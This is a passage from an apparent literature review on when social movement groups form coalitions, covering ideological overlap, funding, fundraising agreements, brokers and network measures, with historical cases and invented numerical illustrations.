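Van Dyke and Amos suggest that the two sets of findings can be reconciled if the amount of ideological overlap partners need depends on the coalition's structure. Occasional or informal alliances can work with only loose agreement, while partners who attend the same meetings and plan events together need to agree on much more. One of their examples is a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands, which had trouble mobilizing people because its members clashed over strategy and how to present their case.

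Closeness could matter because closer partners have to make more joint decisions. If two partners agree on any single decision 95 percent of the time, they will nearly always manage one joint decision, such as whether to sign a letter. If they have to make 20, about slogans, speakers, budgets and dates, their chance of agreeing on all of them falls to about 36 percent. Partners can compromise, and one quarrel need not end a coalition, but a small difference that never comes up in a loose alliance is likely to come up eventually in a close one.

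This proposal fits most of the cases above. The clean food groups needed to agree on one demand, while the AFL and CIO, which were about to merge, needed something near a common program. But Van Dyke and Amos inferred the proposal by comparing studies of different movements and periods, and the pattern could also arise because groups that already agree choose to work more closely. Close coalitions would then show more agreement even if they didn't require it.

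The Boston laboratory campaign fits poorly with Van Dyke and Amos's suggestion that local campaigns need more ideological agreement because they involve a great deal of interaction. The Boston coalition was local and its members met often, but they began with little in common beyond opposition to the laboratory and reached much of their agreement later.

### Managing what partners do not share

The simplest way to limit conflict is to choose a narrow demand. *Saying "Enough"* (2012), a study of Egypt's Kefaya movement, argues that authoritarian states can make this easier during a political opening, because they give opposition groups a straightforward set of "least-common-denominator goals". Kefaya, whose name means "enough", opposed President Hosni Mubarak's continued rule. Groups with very different ideas about Egypt's future could agree on that without settling what should follow.

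Coalitions with a narrow demand usually agree tacitly not to discuss other issues. In the early 1970s Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion, worked with the National Organization for Women and other feminist groups for the Equal Rights Amendment and against sexual and domestic violence. Feminist organizations did not discuss abortion much at the time. After *Roe v. Wade*, abortion became a prominent issue for them, and other feminists came to treat support for legal abortion as part of being a feminist. Feminists for Life, whose position had not changed, had increasing difficulty finding partners. Opponents can also raise an issue that a coalition has avoided, as Oregon's anti-suffragists did with prohibition.

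Partners can also agree on who speaks about what. In labor and community coalitions that John Krinsky and Ellen Reese studied, community groups left it to the unions to represent workers, which helped the partners keep working together. This settles a question of identity that could otherwise come up at every meeting.

Beamish and Luebbers describe in much more detail how partners manage their differences. They interviewed 94 people who had been active in the Boston dispute, 62 of them from the coalition against the laboratory. The coalition listed 58 member groups, but only eight to ten led its deliberations. The Roxbury activists came from a poor and largely African American neighborhood and saw the laboratory as environmental racism. Most of the peace and anti-weapons activists were white, well educated and middle class, and many saw the laboratory as part of a military expansion after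 the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The authors identify four parts of the process that held these groups together:

- Cause affirmation: the outside groups agreed that Roxbury's grievances would come first in the coalition's public case. Important proposals needed a vote of the coalition and also the approval of the Roxbury group's leader and inner circle.
- Strategic deployment: the groups divided the work. Roxbury activists canvassed neighborhoods, protested and filled public meetings, while the outsiders drafted legislation, wrote newspaper articles and lobbied nearby towns.
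- Exclusion: the coalition pushed out people who broke its rules, among them the leader of an antiwar group whom members accused of raising money without telling them.
- Co-development of commitments: as they worked together, each side took on some of the other's reasons for opposing the laboratory.

The division of labor came out of a quarrel over tactics. Some of the outside activists drafted a state bill to regulate the laboratory. They expected it to fail but thought it would bring publicity and leverage. Roxbury activists objected that nobody could demand that the laboratory be regulated and also that it never open. After long discussion, the coalition voted to make direct action and pressure on Boston politicians its main effort. Legislation became secondary, and its aim changed from regulating the laboratory to stopping it. Dividing the work also left the groups with fewer decisions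 to make together.

Commitments changed on both sides. Several peace activists came to see racism as their main reason for opposing the project. One Roxbury activist recalled telling university officials that she objected only to the location. By her interview, she did not want the laboratory in anyone's neighborhood, because she could see no purpose for it except weapons. Her group also began to include trusted outsiders in decisions it had once made alone.

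Construction of the laboratory began in 2006 despite the campaign. As of 2009, lawsuits and a critical review by a National Academies panel had helped to keep it from operating at the highest security level. Beamish and Luebbers count the coalition as a success mainly because it lasted. Some of its growing harmony must have come from the expulsions and departures, since the people who stayed could accept Roxbury's leadership. Several outside activists regretted the expulsions and thought they had made the coalition less effective. Beamish and Luebbers also chose a coalition that survived, so their study can't show how often the same methods fail.

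### One group or several?

Partners who come to share each other's reasons might do still better to think of themselves as a single group. In *"Abort the government!" Alliances between diverse groups and collective action intentions*, Potoczek, Bukowski and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in Poland and the United States, where new abortion restrictions had set off large protests. They asked how people who felt threatened by the bans thought about cooperating with others, and whether this helped explain their willingness to act. Respondents could see the cooperation as a coalition between distinct groups, or they could see everyone involved as one group, which psychologists call recategorization.

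In both countries, people who felt more threatened were more willing to take part in collective action. Among women, thinking of themselves as in a coalition with LGBTIQ+ people helped explain this link in both countries, while thinking of themselves as in a coalition with men helped explain it only in Poland. Among men, thinking of themselves as in a coalition with women helped explain it in both. Seeing themselves and another group as one group mobilized women only in Poland, and only when the other group was the LGBTIQ+ community. The researchers conclude that coalitions that preserve distinct identities do more for women's rights than seeing both groups as one, especially when the ally is an advantaged group such as men.

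One possible reason is that a single identity can hide the inequality that the protest is about. If men and women are simply "citizens against the ban", it is less obvious whose bodies the law controls and who should lead. The Roxbury activists similarly feared that well-meaning white allies would take over their campaign. Keeping control let them cooperate without losing their separate identity.

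The results concern what people intended to do, and many who intend to protest stay at home. The statistical pattern could also arise in the reverse order, if people who already want to act come to see other groups as allies. The participants were individuals thinking about broad categories of people, and they had no budgets or donors to protect. Potoczek and colleagues' findings are therefore more useful for deciding how a coalition should address its supporters than for predicting whether two rival organizations will join one.

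## Does scarce or plentiful money make cooperation likelier?

Researchers have made two opposite predictions about how money affects cooperation between movement groups. One is that groups cooperate more when money is scarce, because a group that can't afford a lawyer or a lobbyist alone may be able to share one. The other is that they cooperate more when money is plentiful, because they can spare staff for joint work and have less reason to fight over donors.

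Published research leans toward the view that coalitions are more likely when resources are plentiful. Van Dyke and Amos cite ten works for this claim and only three for the claim that groups join coalitions to obtain resources they lack. Van Dyke's study of campus protest also supports the first claim. Staggenborg's study of the pro-choice movement is on both lists, so the two claims can't be strictly opposed. The longer list also includes Zald and McCarthy's paper, which offers hypotheses but doesn't test them. "Resources" covers money, staff time, skills and contacts, so a group can have plenty of one and lack another.

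### What a poor group gains, and from whom

The Los Angeles coalition between Korean immigrants and African Americans (Chung 2001) is a good example of pooling because each side had something the other lacked. Two groups that both have experienced volunteers but little money gain much less from each other, unless together they can afford something neither could buy alone. Rivals within one movement are often in that position because they depend on the same donors. The pooling argument probably works better for groups from different movements than for close competitors, though one case in one city can't confirm this.

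ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), a literature review for an American foundation, cites one study of lobbying to report that coalitions let groups do more with less when resources are scarce, and that advocates backed by medium and large organizations are more likely to join. Research on Washington lobbying examines in more detail whether alliances are mainly a tool of weak groups.

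A partner with more money may also expect a say in how the coalition uses it. Clifford Bob suggested in 2005 that disadvantaged movements around the world increasingly look for international allies because they don't think they have the resources or influence to win alone. The Ogoni, for example, made concessions to win over Greenpeace and other allies. Van Dyke and Amos cite several other studies of transnational coalitions in which poorer members had similar trouble. The richer partner may try to control the coalition, and even the suspicion that it is trying can start a conflict. So scarcity makes a group more eager to find a partner and less able to refuse the partner's terms. Some poor groups presumably stay out because of the terms, but studies of alliances that did form can't show how many.

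Economic hardship among the public is also different from a shortage of money within organizations. Brecher and Costello described how widespread economic threats in the late 1980s led to large coalitions between American unions and community groups. Workers who are losing their jobs have a strong reason to act together, whatever the state of their union's finances. A study that finds more coalitions during a recession may therefore show the effect of these threats, and little about the effect of groups running short of money.

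### Why cooperation takes spare money

Members put money and time into a coalition before they get anything from it. Leaders whose own organization is in trouble tend to spend what they have on keeping it going. Time can be as scarce as money. ORS Impact describes a study of community coalitions by Michelle Kegler and colleagues, which found that people who worked long hours or held several jobs could not take part. In rural areas there were fewer people to fill staff posts, so coalitions relied more on volunteers.

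Scarcity can also turn quiet competition into open conflict. Zald and McCarthy predicted that groups with similar goals would clash more when spare money was declining. They cited the dispute between the NAACP and its former legal arm, which became strident when funds for civil rights organizations were shrinking.

Their opposite case is the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which originally concentrated on lawsuits over free speech and other First Amendment rights. In the early 1970s it also took up the Vietnam War, women's rights and abortion, and gained tens of thousands of members through mass mailings. It then competed for money with antiwar and feminist organizations, but little open conflict followed because donations were growing. Many of the new members did not renew when the ACLU later defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois. Zald and McCarthy chose both cases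 to illustrate their hypothesis, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

It is difficult to say how much of the conflict among civil rights groups in the South was about money. Van Dyke and Amos cite Steven Barkan's 1986 article on that conflict for the claims that ideological differences can prevent coalitions, that groups short of resources turn inward, and that coalitions can drain their members and increase competition. All three may be true of the same movement. Competition also seems to have affected which issues groups worked on. Paden used the archives of the NAACP and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a younger and more confrontational group, to study how much attention they gave to President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. Both gave more attention to antipoverty policy in the early and mid-1960s, which she links to competition among civil rights organizations. Rivalry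 can thus draw groups toward the same issue, giving them more to cooperate on but also more to fight over.

Van Dyke and Amos cite Hathaway and Meyer's 1993 study of groups that lobbied for peace in the 1980s among works linking coalitions to plentiful resources. They also cite it, with Barkan, for the finding that coalitions can use up members' resources and make them compete harder. If both findings are right, a coalition may undermine the conditions that made it possible. One way for members to keep their own donors while they cooperate is to specialize, as LGBT groups in Chicago did in Levitsky's study.

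The evidence that plentiful money encourages coalitions also has a weakness. Staggenborg found that donations tend to follow threats, so when coalitions form in years of high donations, the same threat may have caused both.

### An illustration with five budgets

The two predictions are compatible if having more money makes a group less inclined to cooperate but more able to. In a hypothetical movement, every group has fixed running costs of $100,000 a year, and joining a coalition costs $20,000 in staff time and travel. The joint campaign is worth $60,000 to each group, but a group with money left after running costs can achieve some of this alone, so its expected gain from joining is $60,000 minus half of its spare money. It joins if that gain exceeds $20,000 and it has at least $20,000 to spare.

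| Budget | Spare money | Expected gain from joining | Cost of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $20,000 | Wants to join but can't afford it |
| $140,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | Joins |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Can afford to join but prefers not to |

The group that would gain the most from joining a coalition can't afford to. Groups join if their budgets are at least $120,000 but less than $180,000.

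Suppose five groups have budgets of $110,000, $130,000, $150,000, $170,000 and $190,000, and three of them join a coalition. If a recession cuts each budget by $40,000, only two join, and two of the others can't cover their running costs. If a boom instead adds $40,000 to each budget, only two join, because the other three now gain too little from having partners. In this example, more groups cooperate at the original budgets than after either change.

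All the numbers are invented, and the upper limit depends on the assumption that richer groups need partners less. Some campaigns need a crowd, or signatures from many kinds of organization, which a single group can't provide. In those campaigns, rich groups gain as much from a coalition as poor ones, and more money never discourages cooperation. A threat also raises the upper limit. If it makes the campaign worth $100,000 to each group, those with budgets up to nearly $260,000 will join, but a group with only $10,000 to spare still can't. Studies may more often link coalitions to plentiful resources because few movement organizations are rich enough to do without allies, and many are too poor to take part.

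### When can rivals agree to raise less money?

Rivals can also cooperate on fundraising. If ten charities ask the same people for money and the total given hardly changes, much of the effort is wasted. The charities could all agree to ask less often and spend the time on their work. *Brothers in Alms?* (Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, 2014) uses game theory to work out when such an agreement would last.

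In their model, each nonprofit divides a fixed amount of time between raising money and running its project. Its output is the money it has available multiplied by the time left for the project, and each founder cares only about their own organization's output. Fundraising by other groups may take donors away from a nonprofit, or it may make people more aware of the cause and more willing to give to everyone who works on it.

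If the loss of donors is the larger effect, a nonprofit has less money when its rivals raise more. An hour spent on its project then achieves less, so it shifts more of its time to fundraising, which gives its rivals the same reason to do so. All of them would be better off if they agreed to limit their fundraising, but each might do better still by breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

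Whether a member leaves depends on what it expects the others to do. Aldashev and colleagues compare two rules. Under the unanimity rule, one departure ends the agreement, and every member goes back to raising money for itself. Under the aggregative rule, the remaining members continue the agreement. The table applies their formulas for four equal nonprofits to two levels of competition. The middle columns show what happens if one group leaves and the other three continue. Each figure is what a nonprofit achieves, multiplied by 100.

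| What an hour of a rival's fundraising costs a group, as a share of what an hour of its own brings in | All four keep the agreement | The group that leaves | Each of the three that stay | All four raise money separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Three tenths | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With mild competition, a group that leaves gains a little if the others continue, so the agreement of all four doesn't hold. If its departure would end the agreement, its payoff would fall from 17.5 to 17.0, so it stays. With intense competition, a group loses by leaving under either rule. The remaining three raise more money after the fourth leaves, because they no longer have to consider its losses, and the fourth loses more from this than it gains by acting independently. In this example, the agreement survives under the aggregative rule if the share in the first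 column is about 0.19 or higher.

Fierce competition for the same donors therefore makes an agreement to limit fundraising more stable, although the history of civil rights fundraising might suggest the opposite. It also increases the gain from restraint. Acting separately, the four groups spend 59 percent of their time on fundraising when competition is mild and 91 percent when it is intense. Under a full agreement, they spend 50 percent in either case.

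Surprisingly, good faith can also make cooperation less stable. If nonprofits generally honor their agreements, the remaining members will keep cooperating after one leaves, so a group can leave without much fear of the consequences. Groups have more reason to stay if one departure would end the whole agreement. Aldashev and colleagues think the aggregative rule, under which the remaining members continue, is more realistic, since umbrella bodies usually survive the loss of a member.

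Agreements also become harder to keep as the number of groups grows. In the four-group example, competition has to reach about 58 percent of the highest level the model allows before all four will stay in the agreement. The same formula gives about 97 percent for ten groups.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when the awareness effect is larger than the loss of donors, as it may be for a cause that few people have heard of. Each group's fundraising then helps the rest, so they would have to agree to raise more money, but each would prefer to leave the fundraising to the others. If groups can leave together or alone, and the rest continue without them, no arrangement of the four nonprofits is stable. Aldashev and colleagues expect such a field to keep forming alliances that soon break up.

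They suggest that members could protect an agreement by allowing departures only when a majority decides to leave. The departing majority would form a larger bloc than the remaining members. In the model, larger blocs hold back more and smaller ones benefit from their restraint, so the majority would do worse than the minority. It would also do worse than under the full agreement, so it would have no reason to leave.

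The evidence for this consists mostly of examples. In December 1984, during the Ethiopian famine, World Vision broadcast a Christmas television appeal across Australia, despite an understanding with the Australian Council of Churches that it would not run such programs in competition with the council's traditional Christmas appeal. Aldashev and colleagues treat this as a case of moderate competition, in which one group leaves and the rest continue. They reason that fundraising in the 1980s was poorly targeted, so one charity's appeal also raised awareness for others. The explanation is plausible, but they chose it after the event and did not measure how strongly the charities' appeals affected each other. The successful cases they mention are mainly joint appeals for emergency relief, such as Britain's Disasters Emergency Committee. Donors to such appeals already know about the disaster and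 see the charities as helping the same victims, and the model predicts stability under these conditions.

Aldashev and colleagues cite three studies of donors that disagree on whether one charity's fundraising helps or hurts others. In Dutch data on charity mailings, one charity's appeals helped others in the short run but took money from them in the long run. In a field experiment, donors to one charity gave it no less after a second charity began to solicit them. In a laboratory experiment, participants gave more to a charity that researchers promoted, but gave less to others with similar goals by about the same amount. If the Dutch pattern is general, groups in a young movement may gain little from limiting their fundraising, and an agreement to do so may become worthwhile only after the public knows the issue.

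The model leaves out much that matters to movement organizations. Its nonprofits are all the same size, share the results of an alliance equally, and compete only for donations. It defines efficiency by how well the organizations achieve their own goals, even if the people they serve would prefer a different balance. It also covers agreements to stop competing for donors rather than joint campaigns, though rivals that can't trust each other over donors will probably find it harder to campaign together too.

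### Funders who reward cooperation and funders who create rivals

Extra money does not by itself make these agreements more stable. When Aldashev and colleagues added unconditional grants and matching grants (which top up what a nonprofit raises from private donors) to their model, neither substantially changed which alliances would hold. Grants did change how much time groups spent on fundraising. But a group received its grant whether or not it belonged to an alliance, and the model does not let nonprofits pay each other to stay. Aldashev and colleagues note that such payments would always lead to full cooperation.

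A funder that pays groups only while they take part in joint work comes close to supplying those payments. If a foundation covers the $20,000 cost of joining in the five-group example, all five groups join, including the poorest, which could not afford it before, and the richest, which had too little to gain. A general grant, by contrast, helps poor groups join but makes rich ones less interested.

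There is some evidence that paying for joint work helps coalitions last. According to Brian Obach's 1999 study of the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, unions provided support staff and means of communication that were essential to the network's ten years of work. The decline of this support contributed to the network's collapse, along with ideological differences and poor communication. The unions were members with their own interest in the network, so an outside funder might not have had the same effect. ORS Impact also cites Daniel Kübler's study of drug policy in Switzerland, where coalitions persisted more easily when money for research, government posts and new jobs flowed into the field. These resources can come from a coalition's early success, such as a government adopting its program, so they are partly a result of cooperation as well as a cause.

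Funders can also set groups against each other. Zald and McCarthy cite Ronald Lawson's research on the tenants' movement in New York City, where more money from institutions such as foundations and government agencies led to a wider variety of tenant organizations and more competition for the funds. When there are only a few funders, groups can see that a grant to one is a loss to another, and those that get nothing may attack the legitimacy of those that get grants. Zald and McCarthy therefore predicted that publicly known institutional funding would increase conflict.

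Money was increasing during both the ACLU's expansion and the New York case, but only the New York case led to more open rivalry. The ACLU raised its money from many individuals, who could give to one group and still give to another. Whether a movement depends on many small donors or a few large ones may therefore matter as much as how much money it has, and this applies to AI safety organizations too.

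Outside money also affects how many rival organizations there are. Minkoff (1995) found that outside funding played a significant role in the founding of national African American protest, advocacy and service organizations between 1955 and 1985. A funder who wants a more united movement may therefore increase the number of organizations that need to be brought together.

Donors can undo cooperation without intending to. The United Way, an American campaign that raises money for many charities at once, was partly a way to reduce wasteful competition among them. Practitioners quoted by Aldashev and colleagues say that pressure to let donors choose which charities received their gifts revived the competition.

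Funders who pay for joint work also gain influence over what that work is. An organizer writing in The Forge, a publication about organizing, recalled a press conference that seemed to distract from ideas the coalition's members had developed and thought would be more effective. The organizer called the experience a "crash course" in how funders relate to strategy. The same article cites historical research by Megan Ming Francis, who argues that white funders helped push the NAACP onto the path that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against school segregation. A poor coalition with a single generous funder can therefore end up in much the same position as the Ogoni.

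## Who links organizations that do not trust each other?

Two organizations that do not trust each other usually need a broker, or bridge builder, with ties to both before they will believe each other's promises. A grant can pay for their joint work, but it does not give them a reason to believe those promises. Van Dyke and Amos cite ten works for the claim that social ties influence which organizations take part in a coalition, and write that the importance of bridge builders "cannot be overstated". There is less evidence on whether a given coalition would have failed to form without a bridge builder.

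### What a broker does

Suppose a union at a paper mill and a nearby environmental group both want the owner to install better filters. The union suspects the environmentalists would be happy to see the mill close, and the environmentalists suspect the union will drop the matter as soon as the owner offers a pay rise. A retired mill worker who volunteers for the environmental group can help in several ways. She can carry information, such as the news that the group's board has already voted against calling for closure. She can vouch for each side, for example by telling the union that she has known the group's director for ten years and that he keeps his word. She can translate "environmental justice" into a question about the air on the shop floor and in the streets where the workers live. She can also propose terms that might look like a trick if they came from the other side, such as a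 public promise not to call for closure in return for the union's testimony about emissions.

The union has good reason to be careful. *Labor-Environmental Coalitions* (Rose 2003) starts from a model in which labor can join with community groups, but either can also build ties to employers at the other's expense. Suppose the union gains 20 units from the campaign if its partner stays loyal and loses 30 if the partner makes a separate deal. If the union thinks a separate deal is 50 percent likely, it expects to lose 5 units and stays out. If the broker persuades it that the chance is only 20 percent, it expects to gain 10 and joins. The union is willing to join whenever it thinks the chance is below 40 percent.

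Partners also need to keep each other informed. In the 1960s, activists in Northern Ireland were in a coalition with supporters in the United States, who sometimes learned of their partners' protests only from the newspaper. The coalition eventually collapsed, partly because of such lapses in communication, according to a study by Maney that Van Dyke and Amos summarize.

### Unions, environmentalists and peace activists

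American unions and peace activists had many reasons to distrust each other. *Solidarity Sometimes*, in The American Prospect, recounts how hundreds of construction workers attacked antiwar demonstrators on Wall Street in May 1970, encouraged by labor officials with links to the Nixon administration. The press made the attack a symbol of the era. Labor and environmentalists were similarly divided in the "timber wars" over logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest.

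In *Coalitions across the Class Divide* (2000), Rose studied conflicts like these alongside cases in which labor, peace and environmental groups cooperated. He found that bridge builders, whom he called "agents of reconciliation," played a critical part in overcoming the class divisions between the groups. He also gave a separate chapter to finding a common language, which fits his account of how class differences led the groups to misunderstand each other. Someone who has worked in both settings can explain to environmentalists that overtime pay is a matter of principle to union members, and can explain to the union what a six-year lawsuit is supposed to achieve.

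Brian Obach's 2004 book on American unions and environmental groups also has a chapter on brokers. The chapter's title quotes a simple example of vouching: "They're good people, you should talk to them." His earlier study of the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network suggests that such an introduction can change which issues a group takes up. As the members kept working together, they began to support and act on issues on which they had taken no position before.

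Some brokers try to build a shared identity as well as introduce people. *Cross-Movement coalition formation*, an ethnography based on interviews, observation and documents, describes how leaders and "bridge brokers" in the Alliance for a Healthy Tomorrow, a coalition of workers and environmentalists, tried to combine the two sides' identities into one. The survey research on abortion protests in Poland and the United States supported keeping identities distinct, but its respondents were thinking about broad categories of people, while Alliance members worked with each other in person.

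We don't know from these studies how often brokers fail, because people whose introductions led nowhere are much harder to find than people who introduced the partners in a working coalition.

### A person in two groups, or an organization with two causes

The retired mill worker is a broker because she belongs to both sides. An organization can also be a broker if its work spans two causes. A researcher whom both AI safety groups and AI ethics groups respect could link them, for example, as could an organization that works on both sets of problems.

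Overlapping membership mostly helps people understand each other. Staggenborg wrote that when diverse groups have few members in common, their ideological differences get worse, and they have disagreements and misunderstandings that better communication might have avoided. But an ordinary member can't commit either group to anything, and the groups lose her ties when she moves away. A linking organization can sign an agreement, assign staff to it, and keep its contacts when an employee leaves, but it has to satisfy two sets of supporters at once.

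The Coalition of Labor Union Women, an American organization for women in trade unions, belongs to both the labor and the women's movements. Van Dyke and Amos cite Silke Roth's 2003 study of it for the finding that bridging organizations help coalitions survive by defusing conflict between partners.

An organization can also connect two groups without working on both of their causes. The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, put striking factory workers in Mexico in touch with sympathetic college students in the United States, whom they had few ways of meeting on their own. The students put their universities' contracts with Nike at risk, and Nike pressed the Mexican factory that made its clothing to improve working conditions.

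### Hybrid organizations in the antiwar movement

*Hybrid activism* (Heaney and Rojas, 2014) examined organizations that span causes in the American movement against the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Movement organizations commonly struggle to mobilize supporters of allied movements, and Heaney and Rojas argued that hybrid organizations, whose identities cross the boundaries of two or more movements, issues or identities, are better at it.

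Their data supported this. People who had been active in other movements were more likely than others to join hybrid antiwar organizations. Hybrid organizations were also more central in the network of antiwar groups and brought significantly more participants to demonstrations than other organizations did. So the two kinds of broker often occur together, and a hybrid organization can act as a bridge largely because its members bring contacts from their earlier activism.

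The network in this study linked organizations that had been in contact with the same people. This method is good for finding overlapping audiences, and it doesn't depend on leaders' accounts of whom they work with. But it would also link two rivals that appeal to the same supporters, even if their leaders never spoke. The results are therefore stronger evidence that hybrid organizations can reach several constituencies than that they reconcile organizations that distrust each other.

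Code Pink, a women's antiwar group, was a hybrid in how it presented itself. *Organizing women as women* compares it with the Million Mom March, a gun control campaign, and argues that both successfully mobilized women by blending three kinds of appeal: maternalism, equality and feminine expression. Code Pink could attract women who thought of themselves as mothers as well as women who thought of themselves as feminists.

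Hybrids resemble the multi-issue student organizations that helped bring others together in Van Dyke's study of campus protest, but working on many causes does not guarantee that other organizations will welcome them. Inside Higher Ed describes a long history of antagonism between the two biggest antiwar coalitions, ANSWER and United for Peace and Justice. ANSWER usually combined opposition to the war with denunciations of American imperialism. United for Peace and Justice, the more moderate of the two, argued that the broadest coalition would form around ending the war in Iraq, the one issue on which most organizations agreed. An organization is probably better placed to act as a broker if it has members from several movements and asks partners to agree on one thing rather than accept its whole program.

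### Who joined Win Without War

The most precise finding about the role of individuals comes from a study of Win Without War, a coalition of American organizations that opposed the war in Iraq. A chapter by Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer, in the volume edited by Van Dyke and McCammon, traces the coalition's origins. According to Van Dyke and Amos's summary, past collaborations between organizations and the social connections of five key activists explained which organizations joined.

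Every organization faced the threat of war, so the threat can't explain that pattern, but ties can. An activist who needs partners quickly will probably start by calling people she has worked with before, and they will probably take the call. This is fast and brings in partners who already have some idea of how the others behave, but it leaves out organizations that nobody in the original circle knows.

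Katja Guenther found something similar among feminists in eastern Germany after reunification. A women's group in one town had a history of contact with feminists in a Swedish city and looked for coalition partners there. Feminists in another town had no such history and looked for partners in western Germany. Feminists in both towns sought allies, and ties only influenced where they looked. The Win Without War study similarly explains who joined a coalition that did form. Neither study shows that a coalition would have been impossible without the ties.

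### A strike that feminists did not join

No coalition formed when day care workers in West Berlin went on strike in the winter of 1989–90. Feminists might have seen the strike as their own cause, because day care was traditionally women's work. But in *Gender, class and the interaction between social movements*, Ferree and Roth (1998) found that the strikers received little support from either feminists or the labor movement, and that the strike eventually failed.

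Feminist organizations were busy with other issues and did not think the workers' situation was worth taking up. Van Dyke and Amos connect this to a lack of bridge builders. The two movements had few social ties, so nobody inside the feminist organizations could make the case for the strikers. A day care worker active in a feminist group might have argued that low pay for looking after children was a feminist issue, but apparently no such person had enough influence.

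Ferree and Roth give a broader explanation. They argue that movements negotiate which issues belong to whom, and can do so by keeping their distance as well as by cooperating. They contrast inclusive solidarity, which reaches across these lines, with exclusive solidarity. They attribute the failure to weak structural and organizational supports for inclusive solidarity. Brokers would be one such support among others.

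Two other facts suggest that the missing brokers were not the only problem. The Berlin Wall had opened in November 1989, and political groups had much else to deal with that winter. The labor movement also gave little help, even though strikes are a labor tactic and the strikers presumably had some contacts there. If they did, those ties were not enough to win support even from the movement closer to them.

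### How to measure brokerage in a network

Researchers can draw a movement as a network, with a point for each organization and a line for each tie, such as a shared member, a joint event or regular contact between leaders. In a simple example, three unions all know each other and three environmental groups all know each other, but no union knows an environmental group. One broker has ties to all six.

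The six organizations form 15 pairs. Six pairs consist of two unions or two environmental groups, which connect directly. The other nine pair a union with an environmental group and connect only through the broker, so all nine lose their connection if the broker leaves.

A standard measure called betweenness captures this. For each point, it counts the pairs of other points whose shortest path runs through it. If a pair has several shortest paths, each path gets an equal share of the count. The broker's betweenness is 9 out of a possible 15, and each of the six organizations has a betweenness of 0. Betweenness differs from a count of ties, since a leader who knows a hundred unions that all know each other has a betweenness of 0 if she knows nobody else.

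Small changes to the network affect both the broker's score and what happens after the broker leaves:

| Network | Broker's betweenness | Union–environmental pairs that still connect if a broker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One broker with ties to all six | 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The same, plus a direct tie between one union and one environmental group | 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Two brokers, each with ties to all six | 4.5 each | 9 of 9 |

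With a single direct tie, every organization can still reach every other after the broker leaves, although some messages have to pass through two other organizations. The broker's score falls as the network becomes safer, so a very high score for one person reflects well on them but also shows that the network is vulnerable to losing them.

The measure is only as accurate as the list of ties. If researchers miss the one direct tie in the second network, they will give the broker a score of 9 and conclude that the whole alliance depends on one person. The lines also show only that a tie exists, so two leaders who sat on a panel together may look the same as two who have been friends for 20 years.

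### Did the ties come first?

Ties may reflect agreement that already existed. People tend to meet others who share their views, and organizations that agree would cooperate more often even if nobody introduced them. Ties would then be correlated with coalitions without causing them.

This could make ties appear to have a large effect. Suppose 50 pairs of organizations agree with each other and 50 pairs don't. Half of the agreeing pairs form coalitions and a tenth of the others do, whether or not they have ties. If 40 of the agreeing pairs have ties and only 10 of the disagreeing pairs do, then 21 of the 50 pairs with ties form coalitions, compared with 9 of the 50 without, so ties appear to more than double the rate even though they have no effect.

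To rule this out, a study has to compare organizations that agree with each other to the same degree, or look at ties that people formed for unrelated reasons. The Win Without War study partly does the second, because many of the ties predated the war. But organizations that had worked together before probably had similar politics, so the problem remains. Rose's cases are more persuasive because the groups he studied had worked in isolation or in open conflict, so a tie between them is very unlikely to have been a sign that they already agreed.

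Working together can also create agreement. Members of the Wisconsin network came to agree on more after they had worked together, and in Boston some opponents of the laboratory adopted their partners' reasons. In both cases, a later researcher might have thought that agreement led to the ties, when the ties had created at least some of it.

### When the broker leaves, or has interests of their own

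A coalition with one broker is fragile, as the network example shows, because people retire, change jobs or quarrel. Real movements are usually less exposed because they have more than one link. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, studied what happened when a coalition broke up. Ties between the former partners weakened, but groups that had taken no side in the split gained new chances to act as brokers. The existing network softened the effect of the breakup on the movement. Surveys showed no significant change in the demographic makeup of protests under different coalition leadership, although the supporters differed in their political attitudes, commitment and affiliations.

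Meetings can also make organizations less dependent on any single broker by letting them form direct ties. Van Dyke and Amos give the example of the World Social Forum, where progressive groups from around the world meet, exchange information and form alliances. Some scholars credit it with generating the worldwide protests against the Iraq war in February 2003. Internet forums and social media can serve some of the same purposes for groups that can't afford to travel. But whoever organizes a meeting and decides whom to invite is also acting as a broker.

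Brokers may not want to become unnecessary. Someone who is the only link between two sides controls what each hears about the other, and can collect credit, jobs or grants for holding them together. A direct tie between the partners reduces this advantage, as the fall from 9 to 6 in the table shows. Groups that stayed out of the antiwar split gained from it, but that does not mean they encouraged it.

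Self-interest also makes a broker's recommendation less reliable. In the mill example, suppose that half of the union's possible partners would make a separate deal with the employer. A careful broker recommends 90 percent of the loyal partners and, by mistake, 10 percent of the disloyal ones. After her recommendation, the chance of a separate deal is 10 percent, and the union should join. A broker who wants a coalition for her own reasons may recommend many more of the disloyal partners. If she also recommends more than 60 percent of them, the chance of a separate deal is above 40 percent, and the union should stay out despite her recommendation.

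An interest of this kind does less harm when everyone can see it and it aligns with the partners' own. The AFL-CIO had a stake in the dispute between Mexican factory workers and Nike, because its members in the United States lose jobs when companies move production to places with lower wages. Better conditions in Mexico therefore helped them as well as the strikers.

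## Which conditions are enough, alone or combined?

Threats, shared beliefs, money and brokers each help to explain some coalitions, but each has exceptions. Partners with quite different beliefs campaigned together for clean food, and thousands of organizations stayed uninvolved even when the threat was as broad as the Iraq war. ORS Impact concluded from its review that no combination of factors guarantees a coalition, and that a coalition doesn't need every factor. Some combinations may still work more reliably than others. Researchers can look for these with qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which Borland used to study women's organizations in Buenos Aires.

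### Why studies of one condition disagree

A condition may help only when certain others are present. This invented table sorts 20 pairs of rival organizations by three conditions.

| Threat | Close ideology | Ample resources | Pairs | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
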